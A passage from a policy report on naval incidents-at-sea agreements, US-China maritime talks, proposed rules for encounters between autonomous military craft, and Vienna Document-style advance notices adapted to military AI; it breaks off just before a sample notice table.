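The annual meetings have become less regular, with gaps of several years. The two navies met in Newport in July 2017, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Winkler opposed withdrawing from the agreement that year, arguing that its negotiators had designed it for times of tension.

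### Why it worked without inspection

The agreement worked mainly because its rules cover only acts that the other side can see and film. A ship's crew can see a gun pointed at them, whatever the other crew intends. The negotiators kept strictly to this limit with submarines, which the agreement covers only on the surface. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, says that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. Submarines survive by staying hidden, and rules about their underwater movements would have been hard to enforce without revealing those movements. The US Navy accepted the risk of underwater collisions rather than disclose more.

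The practices that the two navies banned had also endangered them both. The Tu-16's crew died in a manoeuvre meant to unnerve the Americans, and either side could lose a ship. Because both wanted to operate freely on the high seas, each gained from rules that protected ships there. The Soviets could more easily accept American complaints when the Americans also changed their own habits.

Naval officers ran the agreement, and they kept it narrow. Before the first review in 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets" and to admit that the Russians might sometimes be right. He was also lucky. An airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev took this for candour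 and told everyone how honest Weinel was. The channel also gave the Soviet navy standing that the rest of the Soviet armed forces lacked. Captain Edward Melanson, who sat on the American side for years, thought this was why the Soviets valued the agreement politically, while the Americans treated it as technical.

Finally, the agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. It contains no penalties, so a navy that caught a breach could only complain, answer in kind or abandon the agreement. As with most confidence-building measures, cheating brought no lasting military advantage, so each government could forgive a breach. Ross writes in a paper for the Japanese institute JIIA that the agreement relied on commanders' self-control.

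These reasons come from a single success, so they may include features that made no difference. Other governments evidently found the model useful. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with agreements of this kind, from the US agreement of 1972 to Turkey's 2004 agreement with Russia. Later US agreements with Moscow and Beijing kept some of the features and dropped others.

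### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a similar forum for encounters on land and in territorial waters. A joint working group met six times and used INCSEA as its model. Crowe and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the Soviet chief of staff, signed the resulting Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities on 12 June 1989. It took effect on 1 January 1990.

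The text, which the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) reproduces, covers four situations in peacetime:

- Troops or equipment enter the other side's territory by mistake or in distress.
- Forces use lasers in a way that could harm the other side's people or equipment.
- Forces hamper each other dangerously in a "Special Caution Area", a region that both governments have agreed to treat with extra care.
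- Forces interfere dangerously with the other side's command and control networks, the systems through which commanders direct their troops.

Under the agreement, forces that accidentally enter the other side's territory are to keep trying to make radio contact and take account of any instructions they receive. They then leave or go to a place the other side designates. There, their hosts must look after them, protect their equipment, help with repairs and let them contact their defence attaché. A Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year to discuss compliance.

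The clause on command networks goes beyond anything in the original 1972 text. A crew whose radio fails cannot film the cause, and may not know whether the other side, the weather or a faulty part is to blame. Article VI lets forces that suspect interference tell the other side, which must quickly stop if it finds that its own activity is the cause. The accused party therefore investigates itself, and the complainant sees only whether the interference ends. This arrangement needs no inspection and can help when the interference was accidental, but a side that is jamming on purpose can say that it found nothing.

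There was little time to see whether the agreement worked, because the Soviet Union dissolved two years after it took effect. Russia inherited the obligations, and in 2008 the US Navy was still telling its crews to follow them. Moss counts the agreement among the successes of military diplomacy but offers no record of incidents to support this.

### Four attempts at rules with China

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). Some experts had wanted an INCSEA for the Pacific, but US officials refused. The MMCA instead set up a forum for discussing safety at sea, with no new rules of conduct. It was tested in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The forum held a special meeting on Guam that September, more than five months later.

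A confrontation in March 2009 showed how encounters between American and Chinese ships differed from those between American and Soviet ships. Five Chinese vessels harassed the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, in waters south of China. One belonged to the navy, two to civilian agencies, and two were commercial cargo ships. The cargo ships tried to snag the Impeccable's towed cable, then stopped in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency halt. In May, two fishing boats came within ninety feet of another American ship, the USNS Victorious, which drove them off with a water hose.

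Pedrozo, who had worked on the MMCA as a Pentagon official, used these cases to argue against an INCSEA with China. He pointed out that navies sign such agreements, but civilian agencies and fishing boats did most of the harassing. He also thought the two countries' views of the law were irreconcilable. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States considers it lawful. Washington and Moscow had a similar legal dispute in the Black Sea, but it covered a far smaller area, and they at least agreed that both could sail the high seas.

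Some of Pedrozo's other arguments are out of date. In 2012 he wrote that the Chinese navy was too weak to treat as an equal, and compared America's eleven aircraft carriers with China's none. China has since commissioned three. He also feared that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige. Melanson's account of the Soviets suggests this might be an advantage, since a navy that gains prestige from an agreement has a reason to keep it. Pedrozo's remaining objection, that international collision rules already exist, is correct, but those rules barely cover pointing weapons or flying fighters close to other aircraft.

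In April 2014, navies from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regional forum, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding guide to signals and safe conduct when ships meet unexpectedly. In November, the United States and China signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the memorandum uses the forum's signalling system, and its ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes repeats wording from INCSEA. The two countries added an annex on encounters between aircraft ten months later. They also agreed to assess the year's incidents together through the MMCA.

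On paper, therefore, the United States and China now have much of what the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1972, but they still disagree about the law, and their memorandum is weaker than the 1972 agreement. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* calls the understandings "ambiguous and voluntary". It discusses a 2018 encounter in the South China Sea in which, by the US Navy's account, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur.

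The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole previous decade. Rules for air encounters had been in place since 2015. The intercept counts come from one side and cannot be compared directly with the US-Soviet figures, which also covered ships and may have used a different definition. China says the American flights themselves are the provocation. The figures suggest that Chinese pilots were following a policy, which a manual of conduct could do little to change.

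### After the Shanghai meeting of November 2026

China suspended the MMCA meetings in August 2022, and they resumed in April 2024. Since then the two militaries have met twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays the South China Morning Post. In Hawaii in November 2025 they went through "typical cases" of encounters between their forces, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. The INCSEA reviews did roughly the same. The Chinese navy's statement on the meeting also condemned American freedom-of-navigation operations. After another round in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese side objected to close-in reconnaissance as well, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’*.

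The most recent meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Presidents Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, says that the officers reviewed how both sides had applied the rules of behaviour over the year, discussed safety measures and settled the topics for a 2027 working group. The American delegation included officers from the Pacific Fleet, the Air Force and the Coast Guard, and the US command described the sessions as talks between operators about reducing unsafe incidents. The accounts of the meeting mention no Chinese coast guard delegate, although civilian vessels caused much of the trouble that Pedrozo described. They also don't report any change to the rules or the number of encounters reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the meetings are making encounters safer.

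## Could similar rules govern encounters with autonomous ships and aircraft?

The United States and China wrote their 2014 memorandum on military encounters for ships and aircraft with crews. Its definition of a military vessel comes partly from Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a warship to have a crew under military discipline. The memorandum therefore seems neither to protect nor to bind uncrewed boats, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that paid for research on the problem. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the retired submarine officer Thomas Shugart lists other gaps. For example, the memorandum says crews should not shine lights at another ship's bridge, but it does not prohibit blinding the cameras an uncrewed boat uses to steer.

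### What Horowitz and Scharre proposed

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that states write an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with rules for how autonomous craft, mainly at sea and in the air, behave when they meet another state's forces. States might also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and officers would have a channel, possibly a hotline, to resolve incidents. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would probably need to put it in writing so that everyone knew what to expect.

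One model for such rules is the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. A rival could check compliance by observation. If an autonomous boat must keep clear of ships launching aircraft, for example, the other navy could check this with radar alone.

Horowitz and Scharre's other, much older model is prize law, which European states developed to govern warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) in wartime. Before radio, these ships were out of their governments' reach for months, much as a drone is when it loses its link. Prize law set rules on which vessels they could attack, how they marked themselves and how they kept captured crews safe. It lasted for centuries but failed with the submarine, which exposed itself to attack if it surfaced to follow the rules. In the First World War, navies abandoned the rules for unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule for drones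 is also unlikely to last if obeying it gets the drone destroyed.

The two authors therefore looked for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For instance, an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives its enemy a reason to fight to the end. For drones they suggested a "shoot-second" posture, in which an armed craft never fires unless someone fires on it. If every state adopted this posture and believed that the others had, none would gain by firing first. But it is hard for states to convince each other, because a shoot-second drone looks like a shoot-first one until somebody fires. Missile warfare at sea also favours whichever navy strikes first, so a state that expects war has a strong reason to switch its drones to shoot first.

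### From an idea to draft clauses

In 2023 CNAS held a workshop in Washington to test a detailed draft with serving and former officials, military officers, academics and staff of AI companies. The Pentagon had just announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous craft within 18 to 24 months to compete with China. According to Founders Pledge, one participant guessed that people spent more hours on confidence-building measures for such craft that day than on all previous days combined.

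The draft treated remotely piloted and autonomous craft alike, since outsiders cannot tell them apart and a remotely piloted craft may switch to autonomy when it loses its link. The resulting report by Shugart, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), recommends specific measures. Several of them, and some from the 2021 paper, adapt rules that American and Soviet crews already followed:

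| The 1972 agreement, for crews | The proposals for uncrewed craft |
|---|---|
| Crews do not shine lights onto another ship's bridge | Neither side blinds the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or its control and communication systems |
| Ships signal what they are doing by flag, light or radio | Uncrewed craft have radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach them, where feasible |
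| Pilots do nothing hazardous near ships | Uncrewed aircraft fly in a way that minimises hazards to other aircraft |
| Navies discuss incidents through attachés and at a yearly review | Militaries consult each other about incidents, possibly with a hotline |

Other clauses have no counterpart in the 1972 agreement. The two sides would keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft and tell each other when a craft had "gone rogue". Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time.

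Shugart wants the United States to begin with its own declaration, matched by statements from friendly navies such as those of Japan, Australia, the Philippines and South Korea. It would then seek small amendments through its existing maritime talks with China, and later a fuller agreement. He told Breaking Defense, in *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" by going first, because it would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway. He concedes that going first might make China more suspicious. There has been some Chinese interest. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

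Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution also ran a crisis exercise set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, the United States had sent forces to support the Philippines, and both sides had many uncrewed craft. Groups of players worked through the crisis with different measures in place. Shugart concluded that both sides might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis, because drones let a government act tough without killing anyone. This explains the right to suspend, but it also means the rules could lapse just as encounters became most dangerous. Defenders of the 1972 agreement, by contrast, valued it because it kept working when relations were bad.

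### Three encounters with nobody aboard

In December 2016 the crew of the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, was about to pick up an underwater glider off the Philippines when a Chinese navy ship sent out a small boat and took it. The glider was a slow, unarmed robot that measured water temperature and saltiness. The United States demanded it back. China said its sailors had found an unidentified object and examined it for the safety of passing ships, and it returned the glider within a week.

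When China seized a U.S. Navy underwater glider in 2016, nobody was aboard to resist or to identify it, whereas seizing a boat with sailors in it would have caused a hostage crisis. Under the two countries' 2014 memorandum, neither side was supposed to board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but its definition of a vessel seems to leave gliders out. A rule for uncrewed craft would have to treat them as their owner's property, require them to carry a mark identifying the owner, and require anyone who picks one up to report it at once and return it unopened by a fixed date. States would probably want an exception for objects that endanger shipping. A navy could easily use that exception as an excuse, since China said it took the glider to protect passing ships, but a short deadline for return would limit the damage.

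In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a large surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters. President Trump prepared strikes on Iranian targets but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American plane flying nearby.

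Both governments thus treated the drone as worth less than a crewed aircraft, which probably helped to prevent a war. A rule would have had to specify how to warn a pilot at a distant base and how long the pilot has to respond. It would also have had to require a position signal that both sides could record, since they disagreed about where the drone was. It is less clear whether the rule should have protected the drone as fully as a crewed aircraft, because that might have made the shooting harder to forgive.

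On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. One of them hit the drone, which crashed in international waters. Russia denied any contact, and the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera. Shugart writes that the Russian conduct would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew. A rule against such conduct would have needed to do little more than extend the existing bans to uncrewed aircraft and add a minimum distance. But the pilots meant to interfere, and according to the 2024 CNAS report, confidence-building measures probably would not have stopped them.

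In all three cases, people chose to act against a machine that did nothing unexpected. These incidents show why states might want rules to protect drones, but they are not evidence about the danger that most worried Horowitz and Scharre, which was an autonomous craft doing something nobody ordered.

### Two autonomous boats meet at night

Suppose two armed, self-steering patrol boats from rival states meet head-on in waters that both states claim. Each is doing 25 knots and detects the other on radar at six nautical miles. They are closing at 50 knots, so they will be within a mile of each other in six minutes and will collide about a minute later.

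A rule for the moment of detection should require each autonomous boat to show lights and broadcast its position, as merchant ships do through the automatic identification system (AIS). A navy can see a breach when its radar shows a boat that is not broadcasting or is broadcasting a false position, but it will miss a boat that is too small or stealthy for its radar.

Each side must then identify the other's boat. The rule requires a boat to carry a mark and send a signal showing that it is uncrewed and which state is responsible for it. A missing mark is easy to see in daylight, but a false one is harder to spot because manufacturers sell the same model to several navies and contractors operate some boats on a navy's behalf. Outside observers cannot tell whether software or a remote pilot is steering.

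The boats must also signal what they intend to do, using a shared radio frequency and a short coded message for each manoeuvre, which the other boat acknowledges. A missing reply is easy to notice but hard to interpret, because the boat may have a broken radio, the wrong equipment or instructions from its owner not to answer, or someone may be jamming it.

The manoeuvre is the easiest step to regulate. International collision rules already require ships that meet head-on to turn right, so an agreement would only need to apply this rule to uncrewed boats and add a minimum distance. Each side's radar would record a breach. The collision rules need some rewriting, because they require a lookout and uncrewed boats have nobody aboard to serve as one.

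If one boat's software mistakes a floating net for a rock and turns left, scraping the other boat's hull, a rule should require both boats to draw back and hold their fire until a person takes over. On a panel recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR thought some maritime systems would be good early candidates for automated "tripwires", limits built into software to stop machines from escalating by themselves.

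The owner of the faulty boat should also announce that it has lost control. Ships already signal something similar with two red lights, one above the other, which mean that a ship cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. The other side can see the wrong turn and any shots but not whether a software error or an order caused them, so a state could ram a rival on purpose and blame the software. An agreement could discourage this by giving the other side the right to tow away or disable any boat whose owner had declared it out of control. Few navies would then make a false declaration, though some might also hesitate to make a true one.

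Finally, each side keeps its radar track and video and sends an account through the agreed channel within a few days. A missing report is obvious, and the two sides' recordings can be checked against each other. Neither navy will hand over its software's internal logs, so a review could establish what the boats did but would have to rely on the owner's explanation of why.

Two ships that take six minutes to close a five-mile gap leave enough time for a person on shore to step in if the radio link works. Two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots would cover the same distance in 18 seconds, so their software would have to contain the whole procedure beforehand.

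### Marks, distances and keep-out areas

Horowitz and Scharre considered marking craft with paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. Pilots do something similar when they tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. The opponent can see the missiles, but a light that means "autonomous" shows only what the owner wants others to believe. Levels of autonomy are also hard to define, and operators have had accidents because they misunderstood the autonomy of their own systems. Even if the light is accurate, a rival could infer from it that perhaps nobody is watching. A mark that shows only the owner, the absence of a crew and how to reach the operator would avoid most of these problems and give a captain most of the information needed to avoid a collision.

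Fixed distances, which Washington and Moscow never agreed on, might suit machines better than pilots, since software can keep an exact distance. But they would be easy to exploit. If a boat always turns away at 500 yards, a rival can herd it out of an area by steering toward it. A line of a hundred boats spaced 1,000 yards apart would also close off nearly 50 nautical miles of sea if no ship could come within 500 yards of any of them. A rule on distance would therefore need a second rule requiring groups of craft to leave gaps for other ships.

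Rivals can check a keep-out area fairly easily, because they can see where most craft are, but agreeing on one is politically difficult. Drones are most dangerous in areas that two states both claim, and a state that agrees to keep its drones out may seem to weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre expected such areas to work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have procedures for avoiding clashes. Shugart suggests a more modest measure: during a period of tension, either military could announce that its uncrewed craft would operate unarmed in a certain area. Governments could accept this more easily, but outsiders would find it harder to check, since they can see a gun on deck but not a missile inside a closed hull.

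The most sensitive rules concern when a craft will use force. A government could declare that its drones fire back if fired upon, and the warning might deter attacks. Publishing more than that would help an enemy provoke or evade the drones. Navies could publish how their craft navigate and keep their rules of engagement secret, as they do for crewed ships. An agreement limited to navigation would be easier to reach but would leave out the behaviour most likely to start a war.

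### Why a state might break the rules

Taking or harassing a drone has less serious consequences than doing the same to a crewed ship, because nobody dies. It can also be more valuable, since a rival may provoke a drone just to record how it reacts, which the 2024 CNAS report calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". This would work especially well on an autonomous boat that reacts the same way every time. A rule against such probing would give the owner grounds for a complaint, but the rival might think the information worth the embarrassment.

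Shugart replies that losing machines may be acceptable, because governments can confront each other through drones and still back down when no one has to answer for dead crews. The 2019 episode supports him. He also recognises that if confrontations have less serious consequences, there may be more of them. His argument depends on governments continuing to treat drones as expendable, and one president's decision in 2019 is weak evidence that they will.

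Another worry is that a navy could disguise a drone as a crewed ship, so that rivals hesitate to attack it, or as a fishing boat. Soldiers who pretend to surrender pose the same problem for the laws of war. Horowitz and Scharre point out that this deceit harms the soldiers' own side, because the enemy stops accepting real surrenders. A navy that passed its drones off as crewed ships would likewise put its own sailors at risk. A state that already uses fishing boats for harassment has less reason to avoid such disguises.

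Such rules would be hardest to apply to undersea craft, because radio barely travels through seawater and a craft that must stay hidden cannot announce itself. The 2024 report concentrates on surface craft and aircraft, much as the 1972 agreement applied to submarines only on the surface. An agreement could still include undersea drones when they surface or when someone finds one, which would have covered the glider.

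### The civilian code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous civilian ships, and the code took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code is voluntary, and governments are to try it out before the agency makes it binding. It requires remotely controlled and autonomous ships to be as safe as conventional ones, and has provisions on navigation, communications, cybersecurity and rescue. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft, finds that the draft also covers such ships when they have people aboard.

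The code applies to cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and that chapter exempts warships. The code could still help, because military agreements borrow heavily from civilian rules, but it is behind schedule. In 2024 CNAS reported plans for a voluntary code in 2025 and a binding one in 2028. The IMO now expects the binding version to take effect in January 2032.

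The IMO is also an unlikely place to write rules for military drones. At the session that adopted the code, its members voted 59 to 2 for a resolution demanding that Iran stop attacking shipping around the Strait of Hormuz and expressing concern about Iran's use of drones there. Iran and Russia voted against it, and China was among the 33 states that abstained (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026).

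Navies might borrow the code's rule that a ship's master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board. The law of the sea requires a warship to have both a commissioned officer in command and a crew. If states accepted that an officer could command a warship from shore, Washington and Beijing would have half the definition they need to bring uncrewed vessels into their memorandum.

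## What could states tell each other in advance about AI in their forces and exercises?

States can notify a rival of an exercise weeks in advance, so its officers know about it before the first boats appear on their radar. Rules for encounters, by contrast, take effect only when a drone is already close to a rival's ship. European armies and the nuclear powers have sent each other advance notices for decades. The most durable ones concern missile launches, which the other side can detect for itself. Such notices are awkward to extend to software because a rival can't detect it in the same way.

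### What European armies announce

The most detailed arrangement is the *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It is politically but not legally binding on the OSCE's 57 member states, which include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. It covers land and air forces in Europe as far as the Urals and in Central Asia, but leaves out most naval forces.

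By mid-December each year, every state sends the others a list of its units down to brigade level, with their locations, personnel and main weapons. It also reports plans to deploy major new weapons. The other states may visit some of the listed units to check the entries. In a separate exchange, states describe their defence policy, doctrine and budgets.

A state must announce a large exercise at least 42 days ahead, giving its purpose, dates, area, troop numbers and types of equipment. Above a somewhat higher level, it must also invite the other members to send observers. Reaching any one of these numbers is enough:

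| Forces taking part | Must give notice | Must invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops landing by sea, helicopter or parachute | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The first version of the rule, in the 1975 Helsinki *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, applied only to exercises of more than 25,000 troops. Armies have shrunk since, and in 2012 the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* reported a resolution to lower the threshold again, but governments never agreed on a new one. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Western negotiators pressed for stronger rules in 2016 and 2018, while Russia preferred to apply the existing ones.

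A state worried by unusual troop movements outside their normal bases can demand an explanation, which the other state must give within 48 hours, and can then call a meeting. It can also send up to four inspectors into a suspect area for 48 hours. But the Stockholm limit of three inspections a year still applies, so Russia's neighbours could use up its quota by spring and be unable to inspect an autumn exercise.

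### Missile notices and the 2014 memorandum

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a much smaller measure in 1988. FAS's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) reproduces the text, which is about a page long. At least 24 hours before every long-range ballistic missile launch, each side tells the other the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice stays valid for four days in case of delay.

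The agreement requires little disclosure. For a submarine launch, a state need only name the sea or the quarter of the ocean where the boat will be, and it may draw the impact area as large as it likes. The two governments also had little left to negotiate, because both had already drafted similar clauses for a larger arms treaty. According to a White House fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1988), the Soviets accepted the idea on a Sunday and signed on the Tuesday.

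The launch-notice agreement has outlasted most of the arms control around it. FAS's *The Aftermath* describes how the United States stopped sending New START data and notifications after Russia did, and RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) records that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. But the launch notices continue, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a Pacific Forum study by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026). They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones fail, as did a planned US-Russian centre for sharing launch data, which never opened.

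Self-interest probably explains much of why both sides announce their missile launches. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of every large launch, so an unannounced test could frighten the other side into preparing to retaliate against the country that launched it. Because both sides announce every launch, each can also learn far more from a missing notice than it could if they announced only some.

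China has refused a launch notification agreement with Washington, citing concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. A country that knows when and where a test will happen can move its sensors into place. China does have such an agreement with Russia, signed in 2009, and it notified several countries, including the United States, before it fired an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. It has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 states have agreed to announce missile and space launches.

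Washington and Beijing have a looser arrangement for other activities. In late 2014, alongside their memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. One annex covers developments in policy and strategy, such as a new defence white paper, and another covers observing each other's exercises. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a troop number above which a side must give notice. Neither government has publicly ended the memorandum, but there is little public evidence of how often they use it.

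### How Russia avoided giving notice

In September 2021 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad ("West"). Belarus declared 12,800 troops on its territory, including about 2,500 Russians. It would have had to invite observers if the total had reached 13,000. Russia's defence ministry told the press that up to 200,000 people were taking part overall.

These figures count different things, so they do not prove that Belarus lied. The Vienna Document counts troops exercising together under a single operational command within the area it covers. The ministry's total included forces at sea and at many separate ranges, and Western analysts suspected it was inflated to impress. A government can therefore give a small number to its neighbours and a very large one to the public, and defend both. It can also divide a large exercise into several with separate commands, each below the threshold.

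Another exception covers exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved. A state has to announce these only when they start, rather than 42 days ahead. In February 2014 Russia used a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops as cover while its forces seized Crimea.

In the winter of 2022 Russia stopped offering even technical excuses. On 11 February, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Ukraine had used the consultation procedure to demand an explanation of the Russian build-up on its borders. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, and Kuleba asked for a meeting. The Baltic states had asked Belarus similar questions on 10 February about its exercise with Russia, and *Vienna Document* reports that Belarus replied that the exercise was below the notification limit. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. The exercise was due to end on 20 February,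 but that day Belarus announced that the Russians would stay, and four days later some of them advanced on Kyiv.

Notice could not have stopped an invasion that Moscow had already decided on. The procedure still had some value as a warning, since every member could see that Russia was silent and that the exercise's end date had passed. But satellite images and American intelligence had already given that warning.

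Earlier inspections had produced more. By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, though inspectors could not enter the areas outside Kyiv's control, and 11 had taken part in five visits in Russia. Russia has not formally left the Vienna Document, but by most Western accounts it stopped sending yearly data and receiving inspectors after the 2022 invasion. Other members still apply the document among themselves, where the danger of a surprise attack is lowest.

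### Two proposals for military AI

Between 2019 and 2021, governments at the OSCE discussed updating the Vienna Document to cover military AI. An analysis from the PIR Center (2022), a Moscow research institute, also includes a section on adapting the document to new technology. Formal amendment became unlikely after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that states borrow the document's provisions for their own voluntary measures.

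Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, accepts that rivals will not open their software or publish its weaknesses. He argues that they may not need to. If a country flies a self-navigating surveillance drone along a border, its neighbour may care less about whether the navigation works than about why the drone is there. States can answer that without discussing code. He picks three parts of the Vienna Document for this:

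- In the chapter on defence planning, states could add estimates of AI spending and research, planned AI-equipped weapons, and new doctrine. They could discuss these at the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine.
- The chapter on risk reduction already asks a state to explain hazardous military incidents through a named contact. It could do the same when an AI system fails, for example when a drone strays across a border, and members could keep a shared record of such cases.
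- In the chapter on contacts, a state that fields a new type of major weapon shows it to the others. It could demonstrate how an armoured vehicle finds its own route, say, without revealing the algorithm or the training data.

To show that this is realistic, Miotto points to cyber security, where OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, a period that included Russia's seizure of Crimea. That suggests rivals can reach agreements during a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that they will then share useful information, especially as Russia's record with the existing chapters is poor. SHR Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* lists a February 2021 report that high-level Russian delegates had, for the first time, stayed away from the doctrine seminar where Miotto wants governments to discuss AI.

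His plan also covers only AI in the weapons that the Vienna Document lists, such as tanks and combat aircraft. It leaves out warships and nuclear command, and it would not have covered the office chatbot that produced the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship. Miotto expects states to volunteer for demonstrations because they like to show off new capabilities, but a display staged to impress a rival may leave the rival more worried.

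*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) examines the European Union's AI Act, a civilian law that exempts systems built only for military purposes. Romansky argues that international talks have spent too long on definitions. The Act avoided some of this by classifying AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as manipulation that causes harm, and sets strict duties for high-risk ones, such as police work. Users must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, while spam filters face no special duties. Developers therefore know early which duties will apply. Romansky also recommends turning broad principles into concrete requirements, involving companies and outside experts in the talks, and setting up a body to gather information and oversee the rules.

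Rivals are unlikely to sign anything that works like the Act, which lets European regulators demand a company's documents and impose fines. Romansky suggests that an exchange of information can work without verification if it concentrates on behaviour and open communication. The history of notices only partly supports this. Launch notices need no inspectors, but satellites confirm them, whereas outsiders can barely check the doctrine and budget figures in the Vienna exchange, which have done little to reassure anyone about Russia. Her idea of sorting AI by use is easier to transfer, and it helps in deciding what a state should announce.

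### What would trigger a notice of an "AI-enabled exercise"?

The Vienna thresholds work because states can easily recognise a force of 250 tanks, but software has no comparable unit. A rule that covered every exercise involving AI would soon cover all exercises, since armies use AI to plan supply routes and translate documents, and a rival would learn nothing from identical notices. Computing power is also a poor measure, because steering a drone takes so little of it.

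A trigger based on how AI is used, as in the EU law, would be more sensible in principle. States could exempt translation and logistics and announce exercises in which software selects targets. But a rival that received no notice could not tell whether the exercise involved no such software or the other state had withheld the notice, so a missing notice would mean as little as it did under the Vienna Document.

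States give advance notice to explain activity that a rival would otherwise see and might misread. A staff officer testing a planning program indoors causes no alarm across the border, so such software is better discussed in the yearly exchange than in an advance notice. Sixty uncrewed boats leaving harbour together do cause alarm, whether software or remote pilots steer them, so the requirement to give notice can depend on the boats rather than on how they are steered.

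One possible rule, with invented numbers, would require notice when 50 or more uncrewed craft operate within 100 nautical miles of each other during any 72 hours. It would count only boats longer than five metres and aircraft heavier than 150 kilograms, because armies now use small quadcopters by the thousand and satellites cannot count them. If the rule counted by command, as the Vienna Document does, a navy could send out 120 boats in three groups of 40, each with its own commander, without giving notice. Counting by area and time would cover those groups if they operated close together, but the navy could still avoid giving notice by keeping them 150 miles apart or sending them out a week apart.

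Another precedent, the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), avoids numerical thresholds. It committed Washington and Moscow to announce one major strategic forces exercise involving heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead. Rivals could similarly announce their largest exercise with uncrewed craft each year, whatever its size. This would be easier to agree on than a threshold and would give officers practice in sending and reading notices. It would not cover their other exercises, which might include one held during a crisis.

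### A sample notice

The table shows a notice for an imaginary naval exercise, with the kinds of entries that the Vienna Document and the 1988 agreement require, plus information on human control.

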